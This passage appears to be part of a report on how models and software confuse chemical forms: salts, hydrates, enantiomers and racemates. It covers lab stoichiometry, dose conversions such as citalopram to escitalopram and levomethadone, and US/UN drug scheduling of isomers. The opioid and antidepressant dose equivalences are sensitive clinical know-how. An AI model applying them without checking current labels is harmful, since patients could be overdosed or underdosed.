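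Chemists use the difference in solubility to purify amines. In a synthesis from *Polymer-based probabilistic bits for thermodynamic computing* (2025), an amine was turned into its hydrochloride, which dissolved in water and left insoluble material behind. Sodium carbonate, a base, then converted the hydrochloride back to the free amine, which was extracted into dichloromethane, a solvent that doesn't mix with water. If a procedure omitted the sodium carbonate, most of the product would stay in the water layer, which a student might then throw away.

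Free amines also evaporate more easily than their salts. The methylbenzylamine in *Impact of crystallinity on the circular and linear dichroism signals* (2026) is a liquid, and the chemists measured it by volume, using 2.3 mL for 18 mmol. Its hydrochloride is a white solid that they dried at 80 °C. Drying the free amine at that temperature could lose some of it as vapour, and the solid salt should be measured by mass, not volume.

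A solution's name can lead someone to weigh out the wrong form of a chemical. Tris, a common biological buffer, comes as a free base (121.1 g/mol) and as a hydrochloride (157.6 g/mol). *Hi-M imaging of chromatin architecture in adult Drosophila brain cryosections* (2026) has a recipe for 50 mL of "1 M Tris-HCl" at pH 8 that starts with 6 g of Tris base, then adds hydrochloric acid until the pH is right. Someone who followed the solution's name and weighed out 6 g of Tris hydrochloride would get a 0.76 M solution that was already too acidic, and adding the acid would lower the pH further.

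Reactivity matters most in the *amide coupling*, a standard teaching experiment that joins an amine to a carboxylic acid through the same kind of bond that links amino acids in a protein. A reagent called EDC first activates the acid, and the amine's nitrogen then attacks the activated acid with its spare electron pair. In an amine hydrochloride, that pair is already bonded to a hydrogen ion, so the amine can't attack until a base removes the ion.

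Mercer University's *The Amide Coupling (Day 1)* has students check whether their protected amino acid is a hydrochloride. If it is, they add one equivalent of the base DIEA (one mole per mole of amino acid), which is 0.174 mL at the experiment's 1 mmol scale.

Confusing glycine methyl ester with its hydrochloride can cause two separate errors. The free ester has a molar mass of 89.1 g/mol and the hydrochloride 125.6 g/mol, so a student who needs 1 mmol but weighs out 89.1 mg of the hydrochloride gets only 0.71 mmol. A student who correctly weighs out 125.6 mg but leaves out the base, DIEA, has the right amount of amine in a form that doesn't couple. Checking the quantities would reveal only the first error.

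A missing base isn't always an error, though. *Coupling in the Absence of a Tertiary Base* describes a way to free peptide esters from their hydrochlorides before the coupling. To check a procedure, a model has to track which form the amine is in at each step, not just search the text for "DIEA".

### Procedures that models write or run

For each reagent, the supplier's catalogue entry, the molar mass and the planned equivalents must refer to the same form. A model might plan one equivalent of copper sulfate, calculate the mass from the anhydrous molar mass of 159.61 g/mol, and have a robot dispense the pentahydrate. Each choice could be reasonable alone, but the reaction would receive only 64 percent of the planned copper. Checking the registry number on the supplier's label can catch the mismatch, because the anhydrous salt is 7758-98-7 and the pentahydrate is 7758-99-8.

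*ActMOF* avoids the problem by listing each chemical's name, molar mass and supplier in the same table row. One acid is labelled only "hydrate", without the number of water molecules, but its molar mass of 174.11 g/mol shows that it is a monohydrate.

Recording both mass and moles also helps. The data format in *Predicting Scale-Up of Metal-Organic Framework Syntheses with Large Language Models* (2026) allows two reported amounts per reagent, such as 0.582 g and 2.00 mmol, which imply a molar mass of 291 g/mol. If the reagent were listed as "cobalt nitrate", this would identify the hexahydrate (291.0 g/mol) and rule out the anhydrous salt (182.9 g/mol). The check works when the recorded mass is what somebody actually weighed. If a model calculated the mass from the wrong molar mass, the two figures will agree with each other but be wrong for the reagent in the bottle.

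Models can also make errors when they adapt a published recipe. *Reshaping MOFs text mining with a dynamic multi-agents framework* (2025) prompts a language model to extract a synthesis and, if it needs modifying, to calculate new reagent quantities. Common nitrates of different metals hold different amounts of water, so a model that swaps one metal for another can't assume the new nitrate is the same hydrate as the old one.

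A limited search for reports from 2025 and 2026 found no documented case of an AI-written or automated procedure that confused a hydrate with its anhydrous salt, or an amine salt with its free base. The search covered preprints and, more briefly, the web, but not news coverage. Such errors may well have happened but gone unpublished, since a failed reaction or a weak solution rarely leads to a paper. The available evidence is about related mistakes in stoichiometry, the matching of reagent amounts to each other.

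QFANG is a Microsoft model that writes laboratory procedures. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Scientific Reasoning Model for Organic Synthesis Procedure Generation*, trained it on patent procedures, which they describe as often noisy, with faults that include inconsistent stoichiometry. In an example they present as an improvement on a wasteful patent recipe, QFANG's reasoning specifies 1.2 equivalents of one reagent, but its written procedure uses 1.1 (0.43 mmol to 0.39 mmol of the other reagent). The gap is small, but it shows that the amounts in a procedure can differ from the model's own plan. QFANG's training reward didn't check masses against moles, and Liu and colleagues list that check as a possible addition.

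Models can also overlook such problems in data they are given. In *Known Good, Known Bad*, Lavinda (2026) gave ChatGPT five versions of the results of an undergraduate adipic acid synthesis, each with one deliberate error. One version listed 2.20 g of product, although the hydrogen peroxide could have produced at most about 0.82 g. ChatGPT missed this error when asked for a routine evaluation, but found it after a follow-up message said that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong.

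In another version Lavinda changed 2.75 mL of a starting material to 2.75 litres. ChatGPT again pointed out the error only after the follow-up, and it then kept its earlier yield of 51.2 percent, although the corrected volume gives 55.5 percent. Lavinda ran each version once, in July 2026, through the free web interface, which didn't identify the model. The test therefore can't give an error rate, but it shows that ChatGPT can find a wrong amount without correcting the calculation based on it.

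*Can Agents Price a Reaction?* (2026) tests more of the steps between naming a chemical and buying it. AI agents had to identify each chemical, find supplier listings, work out the required masses and estimate the cost of a reaction. The best agent came within 25 percent of the right cost on 50.6 percent of reactions, compared with 66.9 percent for the human reference, though stronger models have appeared since. A hydrate error might not affect this score, because the reactions are costed at a 1 mmol scale using the smallest pack that is big enough. One millimole of copper sulfate is 0.16 g anhydrous or 0.25 g as the pentahydrate, so a 5 g pack is enough for either.

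Two benchmarks from October 2026 cover related errors, but neither measures confusion between forms of a reagent separately. *LabCompiler* (2026) asks systems to repair protocols with faults such as a replaced reagent or a deleted critical step, and a missing base in an amide coupling would be an example of the latter. *LabOPBench* (2026) sorts the errors of three leading models into six types, none specific to the form of a reagent, so a salt or hydrate mix-up would be counted under a broader type.

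A general finding from *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) may be the most relevant one about automated laboratories. The main source of errors was an AI agent that made assumptions when it should have asked the scientist. In one protocol, it assumed that the balance didn't need zeroing. The resulting instructions were valid in format, so nothing in them would fail the software's checks. A request for "copper sulfate" also leaves room for an assumption, because it doesn't specify whether the compound is hydrated. The agent could find out by asking the scientist what is on the bottle's label.

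## Enantiomers and racemates: mirror-image molecules with different effects

A racemate and its enantiomers have the same molar mass, so a careful check of masses can't catch a confusion between them, though it can catch one between a salt and its lighter free base or a hydrate and the lighter anhydrous solid. The antidepressants citalopram (the racemate) and escitalopram (the single enantiomer), for example, have the same formula and a molar mass of 324.4 g/mol. Both come in 10 mg and 20 mg tablets, but an escitalopram tablet contains twice as much of the enantiomer that treats depression as a citalopram tablet of the same strength.

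### Why mirror images act differently

The body builds its proteins from amino acids of one handedness, so the pockets where drugs bind are handed too. If a drug fits its pocket by touching it at three points, its mirror image can line up only two of the three groups, because they are in the reverse order.

Citalopram works by blocking the serotonin transporter, a protein that carries the signalling chemical serotonin back into nerve cells. *The two enantiomers of citalopram bind to the human serotonin transporter* (2010) used computer simulations to fit each enantiomer into a model of this protein. Both fitted into the same pocket but faced opposite ways, so the fluorine atom and the cyano group swapped places. Experiments with 15 mutant transporters and 13 single-enantiomer relatives of citalopram supported the predicted positions.

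Enzymes are also chiral. According to *Glossary of terms used in medicinal chemistry* (Wermuth, Ganellin and colleagues, 1998), an enzyme given a racemate transforms only one enantiomer, or acts on one more readily than the other. The liver can therefore clear the two enantiomers at different rates. According to *Chirality of Modern Antidepressants*, the S-enantiomer makes up half of a dose of racemic citalopram but about a third of the citalopram in the patient's blood.

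The same glossary defines the *eutomer* as the enantiomer that is more potent for a particular action, and the *distomer* as the less potent one. The *eudismic ratio* is the potency of the eutomer divided by that of the distomer. With a ratio of 10, it takes ten times as much distomer to get the same effect.

The terms eutomer and distomer are defined for a particular action, so the same enantiomer can be the eutomer for one effect and the distomer for another. FDA's *Development of New Stereoisomeric Drugs* (1992) gives the example of the heart drug sotalol. Its l-enantiomer is a beta blocker, while its d-enantiomer corrects the heart rhythm by a different mechanism. A distomer can also cause harm. FDA links a shortage of white blood cells to the mirror image of levodopa, a Parkinson's drug, and vomiting to the mirror image of levamisole, a drug against parasitic worms.

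### Citalopram: one enantiomer does most of the work

*The pharmacological effect of citalopram resides in the (S)-(+)-enantiomer* (Hyttel, Bøgesø and Perregaard, 1992) reported that the S-enantiomer was 167 times as potent as the R-enantiomer at blocking serotonin uptake. Bøgesø and Perregaard had patented the S-enantiomer, so they had an interest in the result, but later sources agree that it is the stronger one. The FDA label for Lexapro, a brand of the S-enantiomer (escitalopram), describes it as at least 100 times as potent as the R-enantiomer, while *Chirality of Modern Antidepressants* gives a factor of 30.

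This disagreement hardly affects the dose. If the two enantiomers act independently and their effects add up, then for a eudismic ratio r:

**potency of racemate / potency of eutomer = (1 + 1/r) / 2**

A ratio of 167 gives 0.503 and a ratio of 30 gives 0.517. By this calculation, 20 mg of citalopram has the same serotonin effect as 10.1 to 10.3 mg of escitalopram.

The doses on the two US labels follow the same two-to-one pattern:

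| | Citalopram | S-enantiomer in that dose | Escitalopram |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting dose, adults | 20 mg | 10 mg | 10 mg |
| Maximum, most adults | 40 mg | 20 mg | 20 mg |
| Older patients | 20 mg (maximum over age 60) | 10 mg | 10 mg (recommended for most) |
| Liver impairment | 20 mg (maximum) | 10 mg | 10 mg (recommended) |

A pharmacist who dispenses 20 mg of escitalopram for a 20 mg citalopram prescription doubles the patient's dose of the S-enantiomer. That 20 mg of escitalopram is within the labelled maximum for a healthy 40-year-old, but it is twice the recommended dose for most 75-year-olds. The same mistake with a 40 mg citalopram prescription gives the patient 40 mg of escitalopram, twice the maximum for any adult. The reverse mistake halves the dose of the S-enantiomer, and the patient's depression may return without anyone suspecting that the wrong tablets are the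 cause.

Celexa (citalopram) and Lexapro contain different salts, but both brands state their strength as free base. A 20 mg Celexa tablet holds 24.98 mg of the hydrobromide, according to its FDA label, and a 20 mg Lexapro tablet holds 25.5 mg of the oxalate. A program that compared the salt masses would find them almost equal and miss the twofold difference in the S-enantiomer.

A program also can't produce the Lexapro label by halving the doses on the Celexa label. The Celexa label limits citalopram to 20 mg a day in people who have little of the liver enzyme CYP2C19 or who take a drug that blocks it. The dosage section of the Lexapro label has no corresponding 10 mg limit. The approved uses differ too. In the US, Lexapro is approved for depression from age 12 and for generalized anxiety disorder from age 7, while Celexa is approved only for depression in adults.

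#### What the R-enantiomer does

The R-enantiomer of citalopram probably contributes to the drug's effect on the heart. Citalopram can lengthen the QT interval, a stretch of the heartbeat on an electrocardiogram, which can lead to a fatal rhythm. FDA (2012) compared two placebo-controlled studies, one of citalopram in 119 people and one of escitalopram in 113. The interval grew by 8.5 milliseconds on 20 mg of citalopram and by 4.5 on 10 mg of escitalopram, although both doses contain 10 mg of the S-enantiomer. FDA concluded that the QT effect presumably isn't specific to the S-enantiomer. The R-enantiomer's exact share remains unclear because the results come from separate studies and their uncertainty ranges overlap slightly.

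In the citalopram study, the increase reached 18.5 milliseconds at 60 mg, a dose doctors had been prescribing. The FDA capped citalopram at 40 mg, where the agency predicts an increase of 12.6 milliseconds, and did not change the escitalopram label. A language model that applied the citalopram warning to escitalopram, or the reverse, would attribute a real FDA decision to the wrong drug.

The R-enantiomer may also weaken the antidepressant effect. *Escitalopram versus citalopram*, a review, suggests this, citing studies in which escitalopram worked better than a citalopram dose with the same amount of the S-enantiomer. The FDA treats such doses as equally effective. The two drugs' labels weakly support the review, because a fixed-dose trial of citalopram found no clear effect at 20 mg, while 10 mg of escitalopram worked in its own trial. But results from separate depression trials often differ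 for reasons unrelated to the drug. The two-to-one conversion is a good working rule for the dose, but it is less certain that the effects match exactly.

### Ketamine: two active enantiomers with different profiles

Both enantiomers of ketamine are active, so no single conversion factor works for every use. Ketamine is an anaesthetic that blocks the NMDA receptor, a protein that nerve cells use to signal to each other. *Ketamine*, a review of the drug's two enantiomers, gives binding constants of 0.30 micromolar for S-ketamine and 1.4 micromolar for R-ketamine. A lower constant means tighter binding, so S-ketamine binds 4.7 times as tightly as R-ketamine.

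If binding alone determined the dose, S-ketamine would be 1.65 times as potent as the racemate by the formula above. *Advantages of ketamine in pediatric anesthesia* describes it as about twice as potent for anaesthesia and pain relief, which would require R-ketamine to contribute almost nothing. But the same article puts R-ketamine at a quarter of the potency of S-ketamine, which gives a factor of 1.6. For pain relief, *Nitric Oxide Donor Sodium Nitroprusside Reduces Racemic Ketamine—But Not Esketamine-Induced Pain Relief* estimates that R-ketamine is half as potent as S-ketamine, which gives a factor of 1.33. Depending on the estimate, replacing 100 mg of the racemate would take 50 to 75 mg of S-ketamine.

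The nitroprusside study also found that nitroprusside, which releases nitric oxide, removed R-ketamine's contribution to pain relief but not S-ketamine's. An interaction warning based on racemic ketamine may therefore not apply to S-ketamine.

The sources disagree about side effects. *Advantages of ketamine in pediatric anesthesia* says S-ketamine causes fewer psychosis-like effects because patients need less of it. *Ketamine* reports direct comparisons with the opposite result. In one, S-ketamine caused more of these effects at 0.45 mg/kg than R-ketamine did at 1.8 mg/kg. In another, healthy volunteers had hallucinations and paranoid thoughts on S-ketamine but no psychotic symptoms on R-ketamine. The direct comparisons are better evidence, since the argument from smaller doses assumes that both enantiomers cause these effects equally.

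R-ketamine binds the NMDA receptor less tightly than S-ketamine, but some animal studies found it the stronger antidepressant. Some researchers concluded that ketamine must treat depression through another target. *The N-methyl-d-aspartate receptor hypothesis of ketamine's antidepressant action* objects that affinity is only one influence on potency. A drug that binds weakly may stay on the receptor longer or enter the brain more easily, and nobody has fully compared the two enantiomers on these points. *Treating addiction with an addictive drug* reports that S-ketamine is more reinforcing in animals that can self-administer it, so the choice of enantiomer may affect the risk of addiction.

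S-ketamine, also called esketamine, is the drug in Spravato, a nasal spray for depression that hasn't responded to other treatment. According to an early FDA label, Spravato isn't approved as an anaesthetic. At that time, patients had to take it with an oral antidepressant. The FDA approved it for use on its own in January 2025, according to Johnson & Johnson's *SPRAVATO® (esketamine) approved in the U.S. as the first and only monotherapy* (2025). The current label, Janssen's *SPRAVATO® (esketamine) nasal spray* (2026), requires at least two hours of monitoring after each dose and restricts supply to a special programme. Someone who asks a chatbot about "ketamine for depression" could mean this spray or an infusion of the racemate, which differ in dose, route and approval status.

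The basis of strength is also easy to misread in the spray's data file, as it is for colistimethate. The file lists the ingredient as esketamine hydrochloride, 28 mg per device, but the code ACTIM means that the strength refers to the active moiety, esketamine. By molar mass, 28 mg of esketamine is equivalent to 32.3 mg of the hydrochloride. A program that read the entry as 28 mg of the hydrochloride would understate the dose by 13 percent, in addition to any error from confusing the enantiomer with the racemate.

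### Methadone: half the milligrams for the same effect

Methadone is an opioid used for pain and for the long-term treatment of opioid addiction. In most countries it is sold as the racemate, but nearly all of its opioid effect comes from the R-enantiomer. Doctors in Germany can also prescribe the R-enantiomer alone, as levomethadone, and they treat 1 mg of it as equivalent to about 2 mg of the racemate.

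The arithmetic is the same as for citalopram, but a mistake is much more dangerous because too much of an opioid can stop a person's breathing. If a clinic gives 80 mg of levomethadone to a patient who takes 80 mg of methadone a day, the patient gets the equivalent of 160 mg of methadone. The opposite mistake could happen when a traveller who takes 40 mg of levomethadone enters a foreign hospital whose records allow only "methadone". An order for 40 mg of the racemate would supply half the usual dose and cause withdrawal.

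A levomethadone solution of 5 mg/mL and a methadone solution of 10 mg/mL contain the same amount of the R-enantiomer per millilitre. Swapping one for the other by volume would keep the dose roughly right, but swapping them by milligrams would double or halve it.

Matching on part of a name can also cause errors. The Celexa label lists both "levomethadyl acetate" and methadone among drugs that lengthen the QT interval. Levomethadyl acetate is a different opioid from methadone. It is the ester of a related alcohol, not a salt of levomethadone. A program that removed "levo-" and "acetate" as qualifiers could end up with the wrong parent name.

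### Thalidomide: enantiomers that turn into each other

Thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took for nausea in the late 1950s and early 1960s, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Selling a single enantiomer would not have prevented the disaster, because each enantiomer turns into the other in the body. The belief that it would have comes from a popular version of the story, in which one enantiomer was the medicine and the other caused the defects.

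The conversion happens at the carbon atom that makes the molecule handed. This carbon's hydrogen atom comes off fairly easily in blood, leaving the carbon briefly flat. The hydrogen can then return on either side, producing either enantiomer. Citalopram can't convert this way because its handed carbon has no hydrogen.

If each enantiomer converts at the same rate k, and if nothing leaves the body, then a dose of one pure enantiomer changes over time t as follows:

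**share of the other enantiomer = (1 − e^(−2kt)) / 2**

If k were 0.3 per hour, for example, the enantiomer the patient did not swallow would make up 23 percent of the drug after one hour and 45 percent after four, then approach 50 percent. Real blood levels also depend on how quickly the body removes each enantiomer, but a pregnant woman who took only the supposedly safe one would still expose the fetus to both.

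The error can spread through sources such as Chiralpedia, a website about handed molecules, which first presents thalidomide as a drug with one therapeutic enantiomer and one that may be toxic, and only later mentions that they interconvert. A language model or a student who read only the first statement would draw the wrong conclusion about safety. R- and S-thalidomide are different substances to a chemist labelling two bottles, but a doctor deciding whether a patient could be pregnant has to treat them as the same drug.

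Conversion can also run mostly one way. The body turns much of the R-enantiomer of ibuprofen into the more active S-enantiomer, but converts little in the other direction. If 60 percent of the R-enantiomer converts, 100 mg of ibuprofen supplies 50 mg of the S-enantiomer directly and 30 mg more by conversion. The matching dose of dexibuprofen, the S-enantiomer alone, would then be 80 mg, not 50 mg. A model that halves the racemate's dose for every drug will therefore get some doses wrong.

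### Three naming systems

Chemists label handedness in three ways, and each records a different kind of fact.

- **Plus and minus** record a measurement. A (+) compound rotates polarised light to the right and a (−) compound rotates it to the left. Older texts write lowercase *d* and *l* for the same thing, and the drug-name prefixes dex- and lev- come from this system.
- **R and S** describe the arrangement around one atom. A chemist ranks the four attached groups, mainly by atomic number, and looks at the atom from the side opposite the lowest-ranked group. If the other three run clockwise from highest to lowest, the atom is R, and if they run anticlockwise, it is S.
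- **Capital D and L** compare the molecule with glyceraldehyde, a simple sugar. Biochemists use them for sugars, amino acids and close relatives. Most synthetic drugs, including citalopram, have no D or L label.

None of these labels can be worked out from another by name alone:

| Compound | R or S | D or L | Rotates light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Escitalopram | S | not used | right (+) |
| Levofloxacin | S | not used | left (−) |
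| Levomethadone | R | not used | left (−) |
| D-glyceraldehyde | R | D | right (+) |
| D-lactic acid | R | D | left (−) |
| L-lactic acid | S | L | right (+) |
| Sodium L-lactate | S | L | left (−) |

Escitalopram and levofloxacin are both S but rotate polarized light in opposite directions. The last two rows are the hardest for a program to handle, because turning L-lactic acid into its sodium salt reverses the rotation without moving any group around the central carbon. For some compounds, changing the solvent can also reverse the direction of rotation.

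Most of the amino acids in proteins are both L and S, but L-cysteine is R, so the table's pairing of D with R and L with S is not a rule. Cysteine's sulfur atom raises the rank of its side chain, which reverses the direction in which the chemist counts the groups. Converting between R/S and D/L requires the structure, and the sign of rotation has to be measured or looked up.

Capitalization can also change which enantiomer a name refers to. The lowercase "d" in "d-sotalol", the spelling in FDA's 1992 policy, gives the direction in which the molecule rotates light, whereas the capital "D" in "D-lactic acid" gives its relation to glyceraldehyde. Software that converts all text to lowercase erases this distinction. It also makes the name "L-lactic acid" wrong, because "l-lactic acid" in the older notation means the enantiomer that rotates light to the left, which is D-lactic acid.

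A racemate's name may include the sign (±), the letters *RS* or *DL*, or the prefix *rac-*. The full chemical name of citalopram on the Celexa label begins with (±), and that of escitalopram on the Lexapro label begins with S-(+). The labels also name the rest of the molecule differently, using equivalent terms such as "4-fluorophenyl" and "p-fluorophenyl". A character-by-character comparison would find several differences between the names, but only the symbols at the start reflect a difference between the substances.

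### FDA's 1992 policy and the chiral switch

For much of the twentieth century, companies sold chiral drugs as racemates because they couldn't separate the enantiomers cheaply. In a 1997 notice, FDA explained that this had made the choice between racemates and single enantiomers "largely an academic question". By the early 1990s, manufacturers could produce many pure enantiomers on a commercial scale, and researchers could use better laboratory methods to measure each one in blood. FDA responded with its policy on stereoisomeric drugs in May 1992.

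The policy doesn't ban racemates. FDA wrote that developing them "may continue to be appropriate" and that the practice had caused few recognised problems. What it does expect is that a company knows what it is testing:

- The company should know the proportion of each enantiomer in the material it uses for animal and human studies, and should control that proportion in the final product.
- It should develop tests early on that measure each enantiomer separately in blood, and should check whether one turns into the other.
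- It should compare the main effects of the two enantiomers, unless this proves particularly difficult.
- It can usually test the racemate for toxicity. If unexpected harm appears near the planned human dose, it should repeat that study with each enantiomer.
- The label should carry a unique established name and a chemical name that specifies the stereochemistry.

Citalopram shows why the FDA wants blood tests that measure each enantiomer separately. A test that measures both together would give a drug level three times that of the S-enantiomer alone. The FDA allows such a test only if the enantiomers behave alike in the body or stay in a fixed ratio.

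The FDA is stricter about stereoisomers that aren't mirror images of each other. It wants companies to treat these as separate drugs, except in the rare cases where the body converts one into another. It sees no reason to develop mixtures of them unless the mixture happens to be a sensible combination product.

FDA's policy called a single enantiomer "particularly desirable" in some situations, for example when only the other enantiomer is toxic, but it left the choice to discussion with each company. Later accounts sometimes overstate this policy. *New Single-Isomer Compounds on the Horizon* (2014) describes it as discouraging racemates and strongly encouraging single isomers. A model asked whether FDA still accepts racemates could easily have learned the stronger version from its training data and give the wrong answer.

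The policy also offered a shorter route to developing a single enantiomer for companies that already had the racemate. They could reuse much of the existing safety data and add bridging studies, usually a repeat-dose toxicity study of up to three months and a reproductive study, each with a comparison group of animals given the racemate. If the racemate was already on the market, FDA also wanted to know whether the single enantiomer converted to the other and whether it behaved the same way in the body alone as it did in the mixture.

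Replacing an approved racemate with one of its enantiomers is called a *chiral switch*. It can remove a harmful or useless half of the dose and give the company a new patent when the old one is about to expire. A switch doesn't guarantee a safer drug. Dexfenfluramine, the active enantiomer of the diet drug fenfluramine, left the market in 1997 because it damaged heart valves.

The older product often stays on sale after a chiral switch, so prescribers and software must distinguish the two drugs. The approval dates on US labels don't follow one pattern. The label for Celexa (citalopram) gives 1998 as the year of initial approval, while the label for its enantiomer Lexapro (escitalopram) gives 2002. Spravato (esketamine) went on sale in 2019, but its label reads "Initial U.S. Approval: 1970 (ketamine)". A program that used this field to decide whether an enantiomer is a new drug would separate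 escitalopram from citalopram but merge esketamine with ketamine.

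## Enantiomers in drug-control law

Americans can buy the cough suppressant dextromethorphan without a prescription. Its mirror image, levomethorphan, is in the same US legal category as fentanyl. Drug-control law separates these two enantiomers but treats many other pairs as one drug, and it nearly always groups a drug with its salts. The parent name alone is therefore not enough to determine whether a substance is legal.

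### How a control list covers forms it doesn't name

The US Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs into five schedules by their medical use, potential for abuse and risk of dependence. Schedule I is for drugs with no accepted medical use in the United States, and Schedule II has the tightest controls on drugs that doctors may prescribe. The drugs in each schedule are listed in *Schedules of Controlled Substances* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

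An entry names a substance, and a clause extends the entry to related forms. The Schedule II entry "Methamphetamine, its salts, isomers, and salts of its isomers" covers methamphetamine hydrochloride, both enantiomers and the hydrochloride of each, without naming any of them. For some groups, such as the Schedule II opiates, a single clause at the top applies to every drug listed below it.

U.S. drug law defines "isomer" more narrowly than chemistry does. Under the U.S. Code's *Introductory Provisions* (2024), the word means only "the optical isomer", except in two parts of the schedules. Optical isomers, which include enantiomers, differ in how they rotate polarised light. For the hallucinogens in Schedule I(c), the word also covers positional isomers, which have the same groups attached at different places, and geometric isomers, which differ in the arrangement around a double bond or ring.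 For coca and cocaine in Schedule II(a)(4), it covers optical and geometric isomers.

State law can also differ. *Section 11033* of the California Health & Safety Code (2019) generally includes geometric isomers. A model that uses a chemistry textbook's definition of "isomer", or the wrong state's, may therefore misjudge what an entry covers.

The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, the 1961 treaty behind many national lists, works the same way. The United Nations' *Schedules of the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961* (2024) extends Schedule I to each drug's isomers, "unless specifically excepted", where they are "possible within the specific chemical designation". The designation is the chemical name printed beside the drug's short name.

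The treaty's chemical designation for methadone doesn't specify handedness, so it covers levomethadone without naming it. The US list also has an entry for methadone but none for levomethadone. A program that searched either list for "levomethadone" and found nothing could wrongly report this strong opioid as uncontrolled.

### Salts usually count as the same drug

The treaty's clauses also cover salts of the listed drugs, as do most US entries. This makes sense because the counter-ion rarely changes why people abuse a drug, and a list that had to name every salt would always be incomplete.

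A legal limit in milligrams has to specify which form of the drug the weight refers to. US Schedule III includes some combination medicines with up to 90 mg of codeine per dosage unit, with salts "calculated as the free anhydrous base or alkaloid". Codeine has a molar mass of 299.4 g/mol and its common phosphate hemihydrate 406.4 g/mol, so a tablet with 100 mg of that salt contains 73.7 mg of codeine. A program that compared the 100 mg with the 90 mg limit would put the tablet in the wrong schedule.

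The law occasionally schedules a salt separately from its parent drug. The US entry in Schedule I reads "Etorphine (except hydrochloride salt)". Etorphine hydrochloride, which vets use to immobilise large animals, is in Schedule II. The UN treaty instead lists etorphine together with its salts.

### Levomethorphan, racemethorphan and dextromethorphan

Levomethorphan is an opioid, largely because the body converts it to the strong painkiller levorphanol. Dextromethorphan suppresses coughs and has little opioid effect at ordinary doses, though large amounts can cause a dissociated state like the one ketamine causes.

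As of July 2026, levomethorphan and its racemate, racemethorphan, are both in US Schedule II. Dextromethorphan isn't in any federal schedule, but a reader could easily conclude from the Schedule II list that it is. The clause introducing the list of opiates extends control to their isomers, and dextromethorphan is an isomer of levomethorphan. The clause exempts levopropoxyphene and dextrorphan, which the body produces from dextromethorphan, but it doesn't mention dextromethorphan itself.

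The Act itself exempts dextromethorphan. The U.S. Code's *Authority To Control; Standards and Schedules* (2024) provides that dextromethorphan "shall not be deemed to be included in any schedule" because of the Act's passage, though the government can still add it through the ordinary procedure. Erowid (2010) reported in *FDA Considers Whether to Schedule DXM* that the FDA was considering this, but the drug remains unscheduled. A model given only the regulation could apply the isomer clause carefully and still wrongly tell a user that cough syrup containing dextromethorphan is a Schedule II drug.

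The UN document excludes dextromethorphan and dextrorphan in a footnote to the entries for levomethorphan and levorphanol. Software that extracts the list but drops the footnotes loses the exclusion. Extracting plain text from the PDF can also attach the footnote mark to the drug's name, producing "Levomethorphana", which an exact search for "levomethorphan" would miss.

A medicines schedule hosted by ICT Policy Africa, apparently South Africa's, avoids both problems by putting the whole rule in one entry: "Methorphan, including levomethorphan and racemethorphan, but excluding dextromethorphan." The entry ends with "(S2)", which seems to mean that the excluded form is in a lower schedule. If so, dextromethorphan is scheduled in that country but not in the United States, although both treat it more leniently than levomethorphan. South African schedules cover ordinary medicines as well as drugs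 of abuse, so "scheduled" there doesn't mean what an American reader would assume.

### Methamphetamine and levmetamfetamine

The National Laboratory Certification Program, which certifies US workplace drug-testing laboratories, describes d-methamphetamine in its bulletin *Methamphetamine Enantiomers* (2013) as a strong central nervous system stimulant. The l-enantiomer, levmetamfetamine, is a weak stimulant but narrows blood vessels more, which is why some nasal decongestants contain it.

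Both enantiomers of methamphetamine are in US Schedule II. Levmetamfetamine inhalers can be sold without a prescription under a different rule from the one for dextromethorphan. The Controlled Substances Act requires the government to exclude a non-narcotic medicine that contains a controlled substance from its controls if the medicine may lawfully be sold over the counter. In June 2026, the eCFR's *Excluded substances* listed two levmetamfetamine inhalers, Vicks VapoInhaler and one from Aphena Pharma Solutions, each containing 50 mg.

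According to the US Drug Enforcement Administration's rule *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2016), the exclusion applies to the finished levmetamfetamine inhaler in the exact formulation that the company described in its application. Levmetamfetamine outside the inhaler is still a Schedule II substance. The statement "levmetamfetamine is legal over the counter" is therefore true only of two products, while "dextromethorphan is not a controlled substance" is true of the chemical itself under federal law.

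The 2016 rule also shows that a product's details can change while its legal status stays the same. Procter & Gamble told the DEA in 2012 that it had cut the drug in its inhaler from 113 mg to 50 mg, renamed the product and replaced the ingredient name "l-desoxyephedrine" with "levmetamfetamine". The updated exclusion took effect in October 2015. A database that matched products by name, strength or ingredient name could have failed to link the old inhaler to the new one.

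Spelling differences add to the confusion. Schedule II lists "methamphetamine", while the inhaler's label uses "levmetamfetamine", with t and f in place of th and ph. A search for one string inside the other fails, even after the program removes "lev-". The bulletin for laboratories uses a capital letter in "L-methamphetamine" to show the direction of rotation, although chemists use the lowercase letter or a minus sign for that. A program that strictly followed the chemists' convention would misread the bulletin.

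### What the prefix can and can't show

The prefixes "levo" and "dextro" don't reliably indicate whether a drug is controlled. Levomethorphan is controlled and dextromethorphan is not, but some other entries in the table don't follow this pattern. The table gives US federal status in mid-2026.

| Parent name | Levo form | Dextro form | Racemate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Methorphan | Schedule II | Not scheduled | Schedule II |
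| Propoxyphene | Excepted from the Schedule II opiates | Schedule II in bulk, IV in medicines | Not listed by name |
| Moramide | Schedule I | Schedule I | Schedule I |
| Alphacetylmethadol | Schedule II | Schedule I | Schedule I |
| Methamphetamine | Schedule II, except two inhalers | Schedule II | Schedule II |
| Ketamine | Schedule III | Schedule III | Schedule III |

Only the dextro form of propoxyphene is controlled. The dextro, levo and racemic forms of moramide, an opioid, each have their own entry in Schedule I. The levo form of alphacetylmethadol (levomethadyl acetate) has a less restrictive schedule than its mirror image. Ketamine's entry covers its isomers, so esketamine has the same schedule even though the two medicines have different approved uses.

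A system that stores one legal status for each parent name can make two opposite errors:

- **It reports a lawful medicine as controlled.** An online pharmacy's filter might block cough syrup because "methorphan" matched two Schedule II entries. A chatbot might wrongly warn a traveller that dextromethorphan is an illegal opioid under US federal law.
- **It reports a controlled substance as lawful.** If the system takes the status of "methorphan" from cough medicine, a laboratory could order levomethorphan as a reference sample without the registration it needs. The same could happen with pure levmetamfetamine if the system took its status from the inhaler.

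A database that merges records by the first 14 letters of the InChIKey would make these errors too, because levomethorphan, dextromethorphan and racemethorphan share those letters. Using the full key would separate the two enantiomers, but it wouldn't distinguish levmetamfetamine in an inhaler from levmetamfetamine in a bottle, because the molecule is the same.

### Reading a methamphetamine test

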